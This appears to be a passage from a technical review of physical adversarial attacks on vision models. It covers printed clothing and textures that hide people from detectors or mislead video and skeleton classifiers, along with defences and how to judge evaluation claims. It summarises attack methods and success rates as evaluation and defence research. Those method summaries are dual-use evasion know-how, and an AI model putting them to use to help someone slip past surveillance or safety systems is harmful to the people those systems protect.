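Getting both 85.9% and 19.3%, to the one decimal place Hu and colleagues report, takes at least 192 images per outfit, or 64 per actor. The actors were all 25 to 27 years old and 175 to 178 cm tall, so the test hardly varied the wearer's build. Success stayed above 61.5% when the camera was less than 4 m away.

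These physical results are for the detector the attack was computed on. In simulation, the same pattern hid the person from three detectors not used to compute it: Mask R-CNN 92.2% of the time, Deformable DETR 65.1% and YOLOv3 23.3%.

### UV-Attack and unfamiliar poses

Stretching a shirt doesn't reproduce the effect of crouching or reaching up. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) trains a neural model of a person from a short video. Given a pose, a camera position and a light, the model computes which point of the texture map each pixel shows. The attack can then change the texture and render the person in poses absent from the video. Each optimisation step averages the detector's confidence over 100 random combinations of pose, camera, light and background. A diffusion model produces the pattern, and the attack adjusts that model's starting noise.

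In simulations by Li and colleagues, AdvCaT hid a person from Fast R-CNN in 97.2% of images when the pose was fixed, but in only 25.5% when the poses were new. With the same thresholds, UV-Attack hid the person in 85.8% of images with new poses. The comparison somewhat favours UV-Attack, because Li and colleagues computed the AdvCaT pattern on a single pose.

They then had long-sleeved tops and trousers made. With both thresholds at 0.5, the clothes hid the wearer from Fast R-CNN in 82% of frames, compared with 92.8% in simulation. The clothes also worked on two unseen detectors, with success rates of 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR, but did poorly on SSD, an older and quite different design.

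Li and colleagues report other physical figures for the attacked detector without reconciling them. Six videos filmed from 1 to 5 m away gave 92–98%, three one-minute videos gave 80–84%, and the introduction gives 85%. Their formula for the physical success rate is also ambiguous. It subtracts the share of "succeeded" frames from 1, which makes sense only if the detector, not the attack, succeeded in those frames.

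The researchers filmed five people to build the models but don't state how many wore the clothes. The number matters because, in simulation, success fell by 20–35% when they put a texture computed for one person on another. They also give no physical success rate for ordinary clothes.

### Staying hidden for a whole clip

A camera that films 30 frames a second and misses the wearer in 82% of them still detects that person about five times a second. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore optimised a shirt, trousers and a hat over entire walking clips. The loss for a clip is

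L = Σₜ wₜ · cₜ, with wₜ = exp(2cₜ) / Σₖ exp(2cₖ)

where cₜ is the detector's confidence in frame t. If a clip had two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights would be 0.83 and 0.17, so the attack would work mainly on the frame in which the person is still easy to detect. A physics-based program simulates the cloth, with fabrics that range from light and soft to heavy and stiff.

For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues filmed clips of about three seconds, indoors and outdoors, from 12 directions around the wearer. The camera was 2.5 to 3 m above the ground and initially 3 m from the wearer. They don't say how many people wore the outfit. The table shows the results on YOLOv3, the detector the attack used.

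| Measure | Simulated | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of frames in which the wearer was hidden | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Clips in which the wearer stayed hidden throughout | 73.6% | 39.6% |

The share of frames fell by 8.5 points, while the share of fully hidden clips fell by almost half. According to the supplement, each version of the outfit appeared in 48 clips, so 39.6% is 19 clips. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 54%.

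Going by the two measures, most of the detections must also have come from certain clips or moments. If the detector had found the wearer in a random 14% of frames, the chance of going undetected through all 180 frames of a clip would be practically zero, yet the wearer did so in 19 clips. A tester therefore can't work out from the per-frame success rate how long someone would stay hidden.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same clips through four detectors that the attack had not used.

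| Detector | Frames hidden, simulated | Frames hidden, filmed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used by the attack) | 94.7% | 86.2% | 8.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% | 3.9 |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% | 18.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% | 28.3 |

Deformable DETR looked easier to fool than YOLOX in simulation but was much harder to fool in filmed tests. Success against an unseen detector in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the printed clothes will fool it too.

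The study has no control with ordinary clothes, which matters because the simulated camera points steeply downward. FnFAttack, the weakest rival, hid the simulated person in 7.3% of frames at a camera elevation of 40 degrees and in 52.5% at 70 degrees. The most likely explanation is that YOLOv3 has trouble detecting people from above, whatever they wear. Zhou and colleagues put the elevation in the physical test at about 65 degrees, but a camera at that height and distance would be about 30 degrees above the horizontal, measured from the middle of the wearer's body. The angle would reach 65 degrees only if the wearer came within about a metre. Filming the same walk in plain clothes would show how much of the 86.2% comes from the camera angle.

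### AdvTiles at a distance

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed SMART) did include a random control in its simulations. It builds a camouflage pattern from small square tiles, optimising both the shapes inside each tile and the arrangement of the tiles, and renders the wearer with Gaussian splatting. On YOLOv5, the pattern hid the simulated person 97.5% of the time overall, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. A separate test varied the distance.

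| Distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70.4 |
| 6.0 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 41.7 |
| 9.0 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.6 |

The attack's gain over random camouflage falls by almost two thirds between 3 m and 9 m. At 9 m the success rate is still respectable, but random camouflage alone achieves more than half of it.

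Camera angle mattered less. Success stayed above 95% from every side and fell from 98.8% to 88.9% as the camera's elevation rose from 5 to 30 degrees. In simulated tests on other detectors, a pattern computed on YOLOv8 succeeded 97.2% of the time on FCOS, 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26, a model from 2026.

Wang and colleagues had the clothes made, then filmed people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage. The main paper's chart of the results shows success above 90% at most viewing angles for AdvTiles and almost no success for ordinary camouflage. The main paper doesn't give the number of wearers, or the detector and distance used for the chart.

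In simulation, random camouflage hid a person seen from the side in almost half of the images, but its nearest physical equivalent, ordinary camouflage, hid almost nobody. The patterns and distances may differ, but the contrast suggests that the simulated people were harder to detect than real ones. If so, some of the simulated success comes from the rendering, and an attack may lose effectiveness outside simulation even when its physical and simulated results are close.

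### Attacks on models that read video

Action recognition models combine information from many frames, while person detectors process each frame separately. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) describes a physical attack on action recognition models that makes the scene's lighting flicker in a computed pattern, without changing any objects. Because the light falls on the whole scene, the attacker doesn't have to predict how a printed pattern will look from each angle. Strong daylight would probably weaken the effect.

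In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) present TARA, an attack that computes one small round texture that someone can print and attach to a flat surface. The same texture has to work in many different videos, however the camera or the object moves. They tested TARA on three tasks: action recognition (naming the action in a clip), action anticipation (predicting what the person will do next) and future frame generation (producing the next frames of the video).

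To simulate the printed texture, Xia and colleagues tracked a flat surface through each training video and replaced part of every frame:

new frame = (1 − M) · old frame + M · warped texture

The warp gives the texture the right position, size and perspective for that frame. M is 1 where the texture is visible and 0 elsewhere, for example where a hand covers it.

TARA then works in two stages. The first makes the model's internal responses to different attacked clips resemble each other. For each pair of clips it minimises

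log(1 + exp((a − b) / 0.1))

where a is the similarity between a clip's responses with and without the texture, and b is the similarity between its attacked response and the other clip's. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the loss is about 5.0. If the attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.05. The second stage lowers the probability of the correct label, with more weight on clips in which the texture looks small. A clip that shows a quarter of the typical texture area counts twice as much as a typical clip.

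For recognition and anticipation, an attack succeeds when it makes a correct prediction wrong. The table gives the simulated results on clips the attack had not used. Xia and colleagues computed a separate texture for each model, using white-box access.

| Task and model | Black circle | Random texture | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation, V-JEPA2-L | 3.3% | 4.7% | 26.1% |
| Anticipation, V-JEPA2.1-B | 5.0% | 5.5% | 67.1% |
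| Anticipation, AVT-B | 5.0% | 6.1% | 30.0% |
| Recognition, V-JEPA2-L | 5.6% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| Recognition, VideoMAE-B | 10.8% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| Recognition, InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 25.7% |

The two controls average 2–6% across the three models for each task in the table. TARA's effect clearly comes from more than covering part of the picture, except perhaps on VideoMAE-B, where a plain black circle does more than half as much damage. The newer V-JEPA2.1-B is also far easier to attack than its predecessor, V-JEPA2-L.

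Frame generation does not predict a label, so the second stage pushes the generated frames away from those the model would produce without the texture. On clips the attack had not used, TARA raised the mean squared error of the generation model DiLA from 0.024 to 0.067. A black patch raised it to 0.027, and a random patch hardly changed it.

### TARA in print

Xia and colleagues collected 348 real clips. They digitally inserted the textures into this footage and filmed printed versions attached to objects. Their comparison method, EOT, optimises a texture using only expectation over transformation. The table shows the results for V-JEPA2-L, the only model they tested with printed textures.

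| Task | TARA, inserted | TARA, printed | EOT, inserted | EOT, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | 32.4% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Recognition | 25.8% | 28.2% | 21.2% | 23.1% |

Printing and filming seem to have barely reduced the attacks' success, but the samples may be small. The whole collection has 348 clips, and Xia and colleagues don't say how many count towards each printed result. The anticipation figures would fit 9 and 8 successes out of 28, and the recognition figures 11 and 9 out of 39. If those counts are right, TARA beat the simpler method by one clip in anticipation and two in recognition, and the 95% interval for its anticipation result is about 18% to 51%.

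Xia and colleagues' printed control was a white patch in the same place as the adversarial texture. They filmed the two in separate recordings of the same action. Nobody repeats an action exactly, so some predictions might change between two recordings even if both showed a white patch. A second set of white-patch recordings would measure this variation. The black and random controls exist only in simulation, and a printed random texture would show how much any colourful pattern contributes.

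On two other models, TARA reached 58.8% (V-JEPA2.1-B, anticipation) and 50.0% (InternVideo2, recognition) when inserted digitally into the real footage. EOT also reached 58.8% on V-JEPA2.1-B. All the percentages for that model are consistent with a sample of 17 clips, so 58.8% may represent only ten clips. These tests don't show whether a texture computed on one video model would fool another.

### Simulated and physical success compared

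| Attack and target model | What counts as success | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, Inception-v3 | target label in a photograph | 83.4%, average over ten objects | 82% |
| Baseball, Inception-v3 | target label in a photograph | same average | 59% |
| AdvCaT, Faster R-CNN | person hidden in an image, overlap threshold 0.1 | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| UV-Attack, Fast R-CNN | person hidden in a frame, overlap and confidence thresholds 0.5 | 92.8% | 82%; 80–98% in other tests |
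| Sequence-level clothes, YOLOv3 | person hidden in a frame, overlap threshold 0.1, confidence threshold 0.3 | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Sequence-level clothes, YOLOv3 | person hidden for a whole clip, same thresholds | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| AdvTiles, YOLOv5 in simulation | person hidden in an image | 97.5% | above 90% at most angles |
| TARA, V-JEPA2-L, anticipation | correct prediction becomes wrong | 32.4%, inserted into real clips | 32.1% |
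| TARA, V-JEPA2-L, recognition | correct prediction becomes wrong | 25.8%, inserted into real clips | 28.2% |

The table shows roughly how much each attack lost, but it isn't a basis for ranking them. A detection with a confidence of 0.4 counts as a success for UV-Attack and as a failure for the sequence-level clothes. TARA's rates are lower than those of the clothes, but its texture covered only about 2% of the picture in the kitchen videos used for the simulated anticipation test.

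Even a single attack's simulated score varies with the test. AdvCaT scored 99.4% in its own paper, 73.6% in the AdvTiles comparison and 40.8% in the sequence-level comparison, where the camera looked down. The detectors also differed. Testers should run a new attack and an old one on the same detector, poses and camera positions before comparing them.

### What causes the loss

Folds and changes of posture have the largest measured effect. When Hu and colleagues left out the simulated stretching and bending, AdvCaT's physical success fell from 85.9% to 19.3%. Leaving the cloth simulation out of the sequence-level attack lowered the share of filmed frames in which the wearer was hidden from 86.2% to 56.6%, and the wearer stayed hidden throughout only one of 48 clips. That version had already dropped to 58.3% in simulated tests, so a good simulation can expose this weakness before the shirt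 is made.

TARA's texture doesn't bend, but it also has to work during movement. In simulation, a version computed with the texture fixed in the centre of the picture averaged 6.6% success on the three anticipation models, compared with 41.1% for the full attack. On V-JEPA2-L, success stayed at about 40% on footage of new scenes with familiar movements, but fell to about 30% with new movements.

As a pattern gets farther from the camera, it appears smaller in the image until neighbouring colours merge. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from a simulation, not a physical test, in which AdvTiles' gain over random camouflage fell from 79 to 29 points as distance increased.

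Blur has a similar effect at any distance. Someone walking past at 1 m per second moves 1.7 cm during an exposure of 1/60 of a second, which smears any finer detail along the direction of movement. When Xia and colleagues simulated blur, sensor noise, image compression and changes in brightness, blur weakened TARA most, especially for anticipation, and the others had little effect.

The evidence on lighting is mixed. UV-Attack succeeded in 94% of frames at 10 a.m., 98% at 2 p.m. and 92% at 6 p.m. Each figure comes from 100 frames of one video, so the differences may be due to chance. The toy car that Lou, Liang and colleagues photographed was much easier to detect in strong or low light than in normal light, so the effectiveness of some textures does depend on lighting.

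Printed colours differ from those on a screen, so researchers correct for the shift. Zhou and colleagues convert six colours per garment to printer inks and back, then restrict the attack to the resulting colours. Hu and colleagues adjust the digital colours to match printed fabric. Neither group made clothes without the correction, so the loss from colour shift alone remains unmeasured. TARA's comparison of inserted and printed textures comes closest to measuring this, and it found almost no loss from printing and filming together.

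No physical test isolates occlusion either. In a simulated test, UV-Attack succeeded 84% of the time with the pattern on the torso, arms and thighs, but only 23% with the pattern on the torso alone. Removing the hat from the sequence-level outfit cut the share of filmed frames in which the wearer went undetected from 86.2% to 61.7%. Both results show that the attacks need to cover most of the body. They don't show what happens when a table hides someone's legs, because the table hides part of the person from the detector as well as part of the pattern.

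## Judging a claim that an attack works in the real world

Published tests differ in what they count as success, what they compare the attack with, and how many people or objects they film. A few checks apply to all of them, and anyone planning a new test can settle these points before filming.

### Clean runs, controls and held-out conditions

The first step is to list the gaps the attack crossed in a single run: to another model, another data type, another renderer, or a printed object or live performer. Success in separate tests doesn't count as a combined result.

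The next step is to measure how often the whole system, from the camera to the final output, fails without any attack. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m away. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% on the detector YOLOv2, which matches the plain average of the detector's miss rates over nine distance ranges. The same average for an ordinary stop sign, calculated from their detection rates, is as high as 66.4% because YOLOv2 detected no ordinary sign beyond 20 m. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

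The control condition should go through the same pipeline as the attack. For a shirt, the control should be a random pattern with similar colours and patch sizes, printed on the same fabric. For a skeleton, it should be ordinary movement of the same size, which CIASA's video test lacked. A blank control, like the white patch in TARA's printed test, is weaker. The results for clean, control and attacked inputs should also be kept separate. Pestana and colleagues seem to have mixed clean and attacked results in their baseline.

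Finally, the test should include models, views and renderers that were not used to develop the attack. Hull and colleagues describe attacks computed in the PyTorch3D renderer and tested in scenes rendered with Blender or Unity. Selecting the attack is also part of development, so if someone tries 20 textures on a "held-out" detector and publishes the best one, that detector no longer provides an independent test. An operator who cares about only one installed system can skip the other models but still needs new views and new people.

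### Thousands of frames, few trials

A short video contains hundreds of frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If each clip has m frames, and the outcomes within a clip have an average correlation of ρ, the frames are worth about

number of frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten clips of 300 frames with ρ = 0.1 are worth about 97 independent frames instead of 3,000. A success rate of 90% then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±6 points instead of ±1.

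Even the wider interval applies only to more clips of the same wearers. To make a claim about new wearers, a tester has to film several people, calculate a success rate for each and report how much the rates vary.

A measured success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

### A ten-second walk

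In an invented example, a person in an adversarial shirt walks past a camera for ten seconds at 30 frames a second. The detector misses the person in 95% of frames, so it detects them in 15 of the 300 on average. The table shows how often the system would raise an alarm under two rules, and the attack has the same 95% success rate per frame in all four rows.

| How the detections fall | Alarm after one detection | Alarm after three in a row |
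|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | almost 100% of walks | 3.5% |
| In independent one-second blocks | 40% | 40% |
| In whole walks, detected throughout or never | 5% | 5% |
| In the same half-second of every walk | 100% | 100% |

If the frames are independent, the wearer's chance of going undetected in all 300 is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. If detections come in one-second blocks, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Correlation therefore helps the wearer against a system that reacts to a single detection, but against a system that waits for three in a row, one-second blocks make an alarm more than ten times as likely as independent frames do.

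The last row is the easiest to overlook. It describes a shirt that fails at one angle, but everyone who passes the camera has to turn through that angle. The system therefore detects every wearer, even though the average over all frames looks excellent.

A tester should record the outcome of each encounter under the operator's actual alarm rule. Zhou and colleagues reported results for whole clips as well as single frames, and their filmed outfit did far worse on whole clips. Similarly, a skeleton recogniser that runs continuously labels overlapping windows of video, so an attack has to work wherever a window begins.

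### What the rest of the system does with an error

Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested whether missed stop signs would make a car break the law. They ran a driving simulator using the miss rates measured on the road, a tracker, a route planner from Baidu Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot. The tracker predicts where a sign should appear next, so it can keep following the sign when the detector misses it in some frames.

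Five combinations of attack and detector each had ten runs at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The car never crossed the stop line, although the attacks' average success rate on the detectors was about 45%. With only 30 runs per combination, the true violation rate for each could still be as high as 10%.

The attacks mostly worked at distances where they did no harm. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 m to stop. One attack cut YOLOv3's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% between 20 and 25 m, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The tracker was therefore following the sign before the car needed to brake.

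However, the simulation dropped each detection independently at random, which makes long runs of misses rare. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 5 m in about 11 frames, assuming 30 frames a second. With a 60% miss rate and independent misses, the detector would miss the sign in all 11 frames only 0.4% of the time. If the misses always came together, it would do so 60% of the time. Real misses probably fall between these extremes, so the simulation may understate the risk.

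Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which adjusts an attack to the sizes at which a car would see the sign and the distance the car needs to brake. This raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since the earlier rate was zero. The older attacks had failed at least partly because their designers hadn't aimed at the distances that matter. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking makes attacks on driving systems harder but doesn't stop carefully made ones.

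### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

A defence changes the system, so an old attack may fail only because it was designed for the undefended version. An adaptive attack, which is recomputed with full knowledge of the defence, tests whether the weakness remains. For example, if a defence smooths the motion, the attacker would replace rapid shaking with slower movement.

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors it would have helped to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) documented how often researchers had missed this. Attacks designed around the problem got past seven of the nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year.

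### Defences for skeleton models

Zheng and colleagues' plug-in defence combines the classifier's outputs for many noisy, smoothed copies of a skeleton and needs no retraining. On NTU's cross-subject split, with noise of 0.01, it correctly classified between 42% and 67% of attacked skeletons, depending on the model and attack type. Doubling the noise worsened five of eight results across the two NTU splits. The accuracies they quote for unaltered skeletons, 86.5% to 95.1%, come from the models' original papers, so it is unclear how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

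Zheng and colleagues didn't try an adaptive attack, such as one that averages the gradient over the random noise. In Chang and colleagues' tests, this averaging nearly doubled SMART's success rate against one classifier with a similar defence.

Random noise can also provide a guarantee. Suppose the classifier gives the right label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and gives any other label to at most p_B. No change shorter than

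R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then alter the most common answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.023. Zheng and colleagues' own untargeted attacks on HCN moved skeletons by a total distance of 0.33 in the cross-view test, far outside the guarantee. In a separate test, they trained HCN on noisy skeletons and could guarantee about half of its answers up to a distance of 0.5. This lowered its accuracy on clean skeletons by 10–20%.

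Cao and colleagues report that a defence of this type stopped ISAAC-K in only 0–7% of cases, but they counted a skeleton as defended only if it lay within the guaranteed distance R. A skeleton beyond R may still receive the right label, so their figure doesn't measure how often the defence works in practice. Small changes to many coordinates quickly add up to a distance beyond R. Moving 18 joints by 0.01 in each of three dimensions over 60 frames gives a total distance of √3,240 × 0.01, or 0.57.

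Bayesian defences account for uncertainty about the model by combining several plausible versions of it, so an attack has to fool the combination. Cao and colleagues tested BEAT, which adds adversarial training on changes that stay close to natural motion. ISAAC-K still succeeded at least 97% of the time against six graph networks, though it usually needed a few more queries. In BEAT's original paper, the defence weakened the BASAR attack. Cao and colleagues attribute its failure against ISAAC-K to differences between ISAAC-K's changes and the ones in BEAT's training. ISAAC-K's large bound of 0.4 may also allow changes that BEAT was never meant to withstand.

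Cao and colleagues then tried four defences of their own, each of which trained ST-GCN++ on a different version of their attack.

| Attack used in training and testing | Success before | Success after | Average queries before | Average queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAAC-K | 98% | 90% | 30 | 38 |
| ISAAC-N, legs swapped | 18% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| ISAAC-N, then changes to the legs | 76% | 65% | 201 | 237 |
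| ISAAC-N, then changes to all joints | 98% | 86% | 63 | 79 |

Three of the attacks query the model as they search, so they automatically adapted to the retrained version. Retraining helped, but not enough to protect a system. Cao and colleagues suggest that the training attacks, which took only five gradient steps, were too weak. They also trained the three ISAAC-N defences only on sitting legs, so a test with crouching legs would show whether the model had learned to handle postures other than sitting.

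### One outfit against nine defences

Most defences for person detectors are designed to stop printed patches, which cover much less of the body than clothing does. In October 2025, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested whether these defences also work against a full outfit. A preliminary test used FNC, which limits unusually strong responses inside the detector. FNC helped against standard-size patches, but an adaptive attack removed its advantage when the patches were 1.5 times as wide.

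The researchers then made a shirt and trousers with a texture computed on three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN: one without a defence, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. Two actors, 178 to 188 cm tall, wore the outfit and turned in circles 4 m from the camera. An attack succeeded if no "person" box had a confidence and an overlap with the true box that were both above 0.5.

The table compares this outfit with one computed only on the undefended detector.

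| Defence | How it works | Success: outfit computed without defences | Success: outfit computed on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | trains on images with faint adversarial noise | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| FNC | limits strong internal responses | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LGS | suppresses areas with sharp changes in colour | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | filters areas with dense detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
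| SAC | outlines suspected patches and removes them | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| APE | finds and limits unusual internal responses | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| UDF | adds a specially trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | finds areas with dense detail and paints over them | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | uses a trained model to find patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The results for adversarial training show most clearly why adaptive attacks matter. Adversarial training cut the first outfit's success rate to 5.5%, but a third outfit, computed specifically on the adversarially trained detector, succeeded 76.6% of the time.

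The outfit computed on three versions also beat seven defences that its designers left out of the optimisation. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence for all four outfits in the study, so they probably never identified the clothes as a patch. Simulation predicted the ranking of the defences poorly. Jedi ranked first against this outfit in simulation but only fifth on film.

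The physical success rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, presumably the number of images. The 64.8% rate would then mean the attack succeeded on 83 images, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 73% if the images were independent. The images came from only two people turning on the spot, so the real uncertainty is larger. Every defence protected the same base detector, and the physical test had no control with ordinary or randomly patterned clothes.

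In the simulated tests, the undefended detector had an average precision of 88.5% on people with a random texture, but adding the SAC defence lowered this to 48.5%. SAC may have erased parts of the harmless pattern along with the person wearing it. A defended system therefore needs its own clean and control runs.

The outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence when seen from the front. Most defences did best when the actor stood side-on, where less of the pattern was visible. The outfit's success rate also fell with distance for all the defences except adversarial training and Jedi, though it stayed above 20%. A camera that sees people from several sides would give most of these defences a better chance than a single camera facing the entrance.

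### Do moving cameras defeat these attacks?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (July 2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car would correctly read an attacked sign in most frames. They printed stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 m, the detector YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by an iterated gradient-sign attack and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

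The clean result at 1.5 m weakens this evidence, because the detector already missed 72% of unaltered signs, so an attack could do little further damage. In the same paper, however, a one-step attack on a traffic-sign classifier was more effective at the greater distance, probably because its pattern was coarser. Recognition of the altered signs fell from 47% at 0.5 m to 7% at 1.5 m, while recognition of unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. These figures come from only 30 signs, but they suggest that distance affects some patterns less than others and doesn't defeat all of them.

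None of these attacks accounted for different views during optimisation. Athalye and colleagues did so when they optimised the texture of a turtle, which fooled a classifier in nearly every photograph. Three members of the 2017 group, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, also revised their position within months. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the changes had to be large. The original argument still applies to faint patterns computed for a single view.

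### Would an attacker bother?

A different objection is that attackers may not need these attacks, even if they can work. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that much research on defences had studied artificial games instead of actual security problems. They asked what an attacker wants, what the attacker may change, and whether there is an easier way to get the same result. Goodfellow, who had introduced the gradient-sign attack, was a co-author.

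Gilmer and colleagues' best example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the video. The viewers want to watch the match and don't mind visible changes, so the attacker can crop the picture or film a television screen instead of making an imperceptible change. Gilmer and colleagues say that people really do this.

Judged by the same questions, the case for many skeleton attacks has a weakness. An imperceptible change to a skeleton matters only if someone can compare it with the original, which a guard can't. Adversarial clothes have a more plausible purpose, since they only need to avoid looking suspicious. But someone who wants to hide their identity can also cover their face. Nguyen and colleagues describe masks, make-up and LED glasses that interfere with recognition, and a realistic mask of an artist's face that sold for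 $200. They say these hand-designed methods usually work only on simpler detection and recognition software. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the usual assumptions about attackers apply to vision systems in use.

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues summed up a related objection as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group couldn't identify a real attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion, where attackers can't see the model's gradients and simple blind changes are easier to make.

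But attackers don't necessarily need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. BASAR and ISAAC-K attack skeleton models similarly, using only the labels the models return. Such attackers still need to test each attempt, which a closed camera system may not allow.

The argument that an attack is easy to reuse is stronger for textures. Computing a texture takes expertise, but a printer can copy it and anyone can wear it. The October 2025 outfit shows that one design can work against several defences without its wearer knowing which is in use. Reuse also helps the defender, who can photograph a widely sold shirt and train the detector on it. As Gilmer and colleagues note, the defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first. The attacker can respond with a new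 design, so which side has the advantage depends on how quickly each can update.

The attacks are also useful for testing, even if no criminal uses one. An optimised attack finds errors that random testing would almost never reach. If 20 coordinates can each move up or down, a random test has about a one in a million chance of hitting the most harmful combination. But an optimised attack tests only the changes its designer allowed. A system that withstands small joint movements may still fail when someone crouches, so an operator should test coats, masks and unusual postures before paying for a computed attack.

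Evidence that these attacks are used outside research is hard to gather. Gilmer and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues describe cases such as re-filmed broadcasts and masks worn in robberies, but none involves a computed texture or skeleton. Apruzzese and colleagues found no attacker who computed gradients, which is some evidence that such attacks were rare in 2022. It is weaker evidence about attacks on cameras, because when a detector misses a person, no alarm goes off and the operator has no reason to examine the footage.
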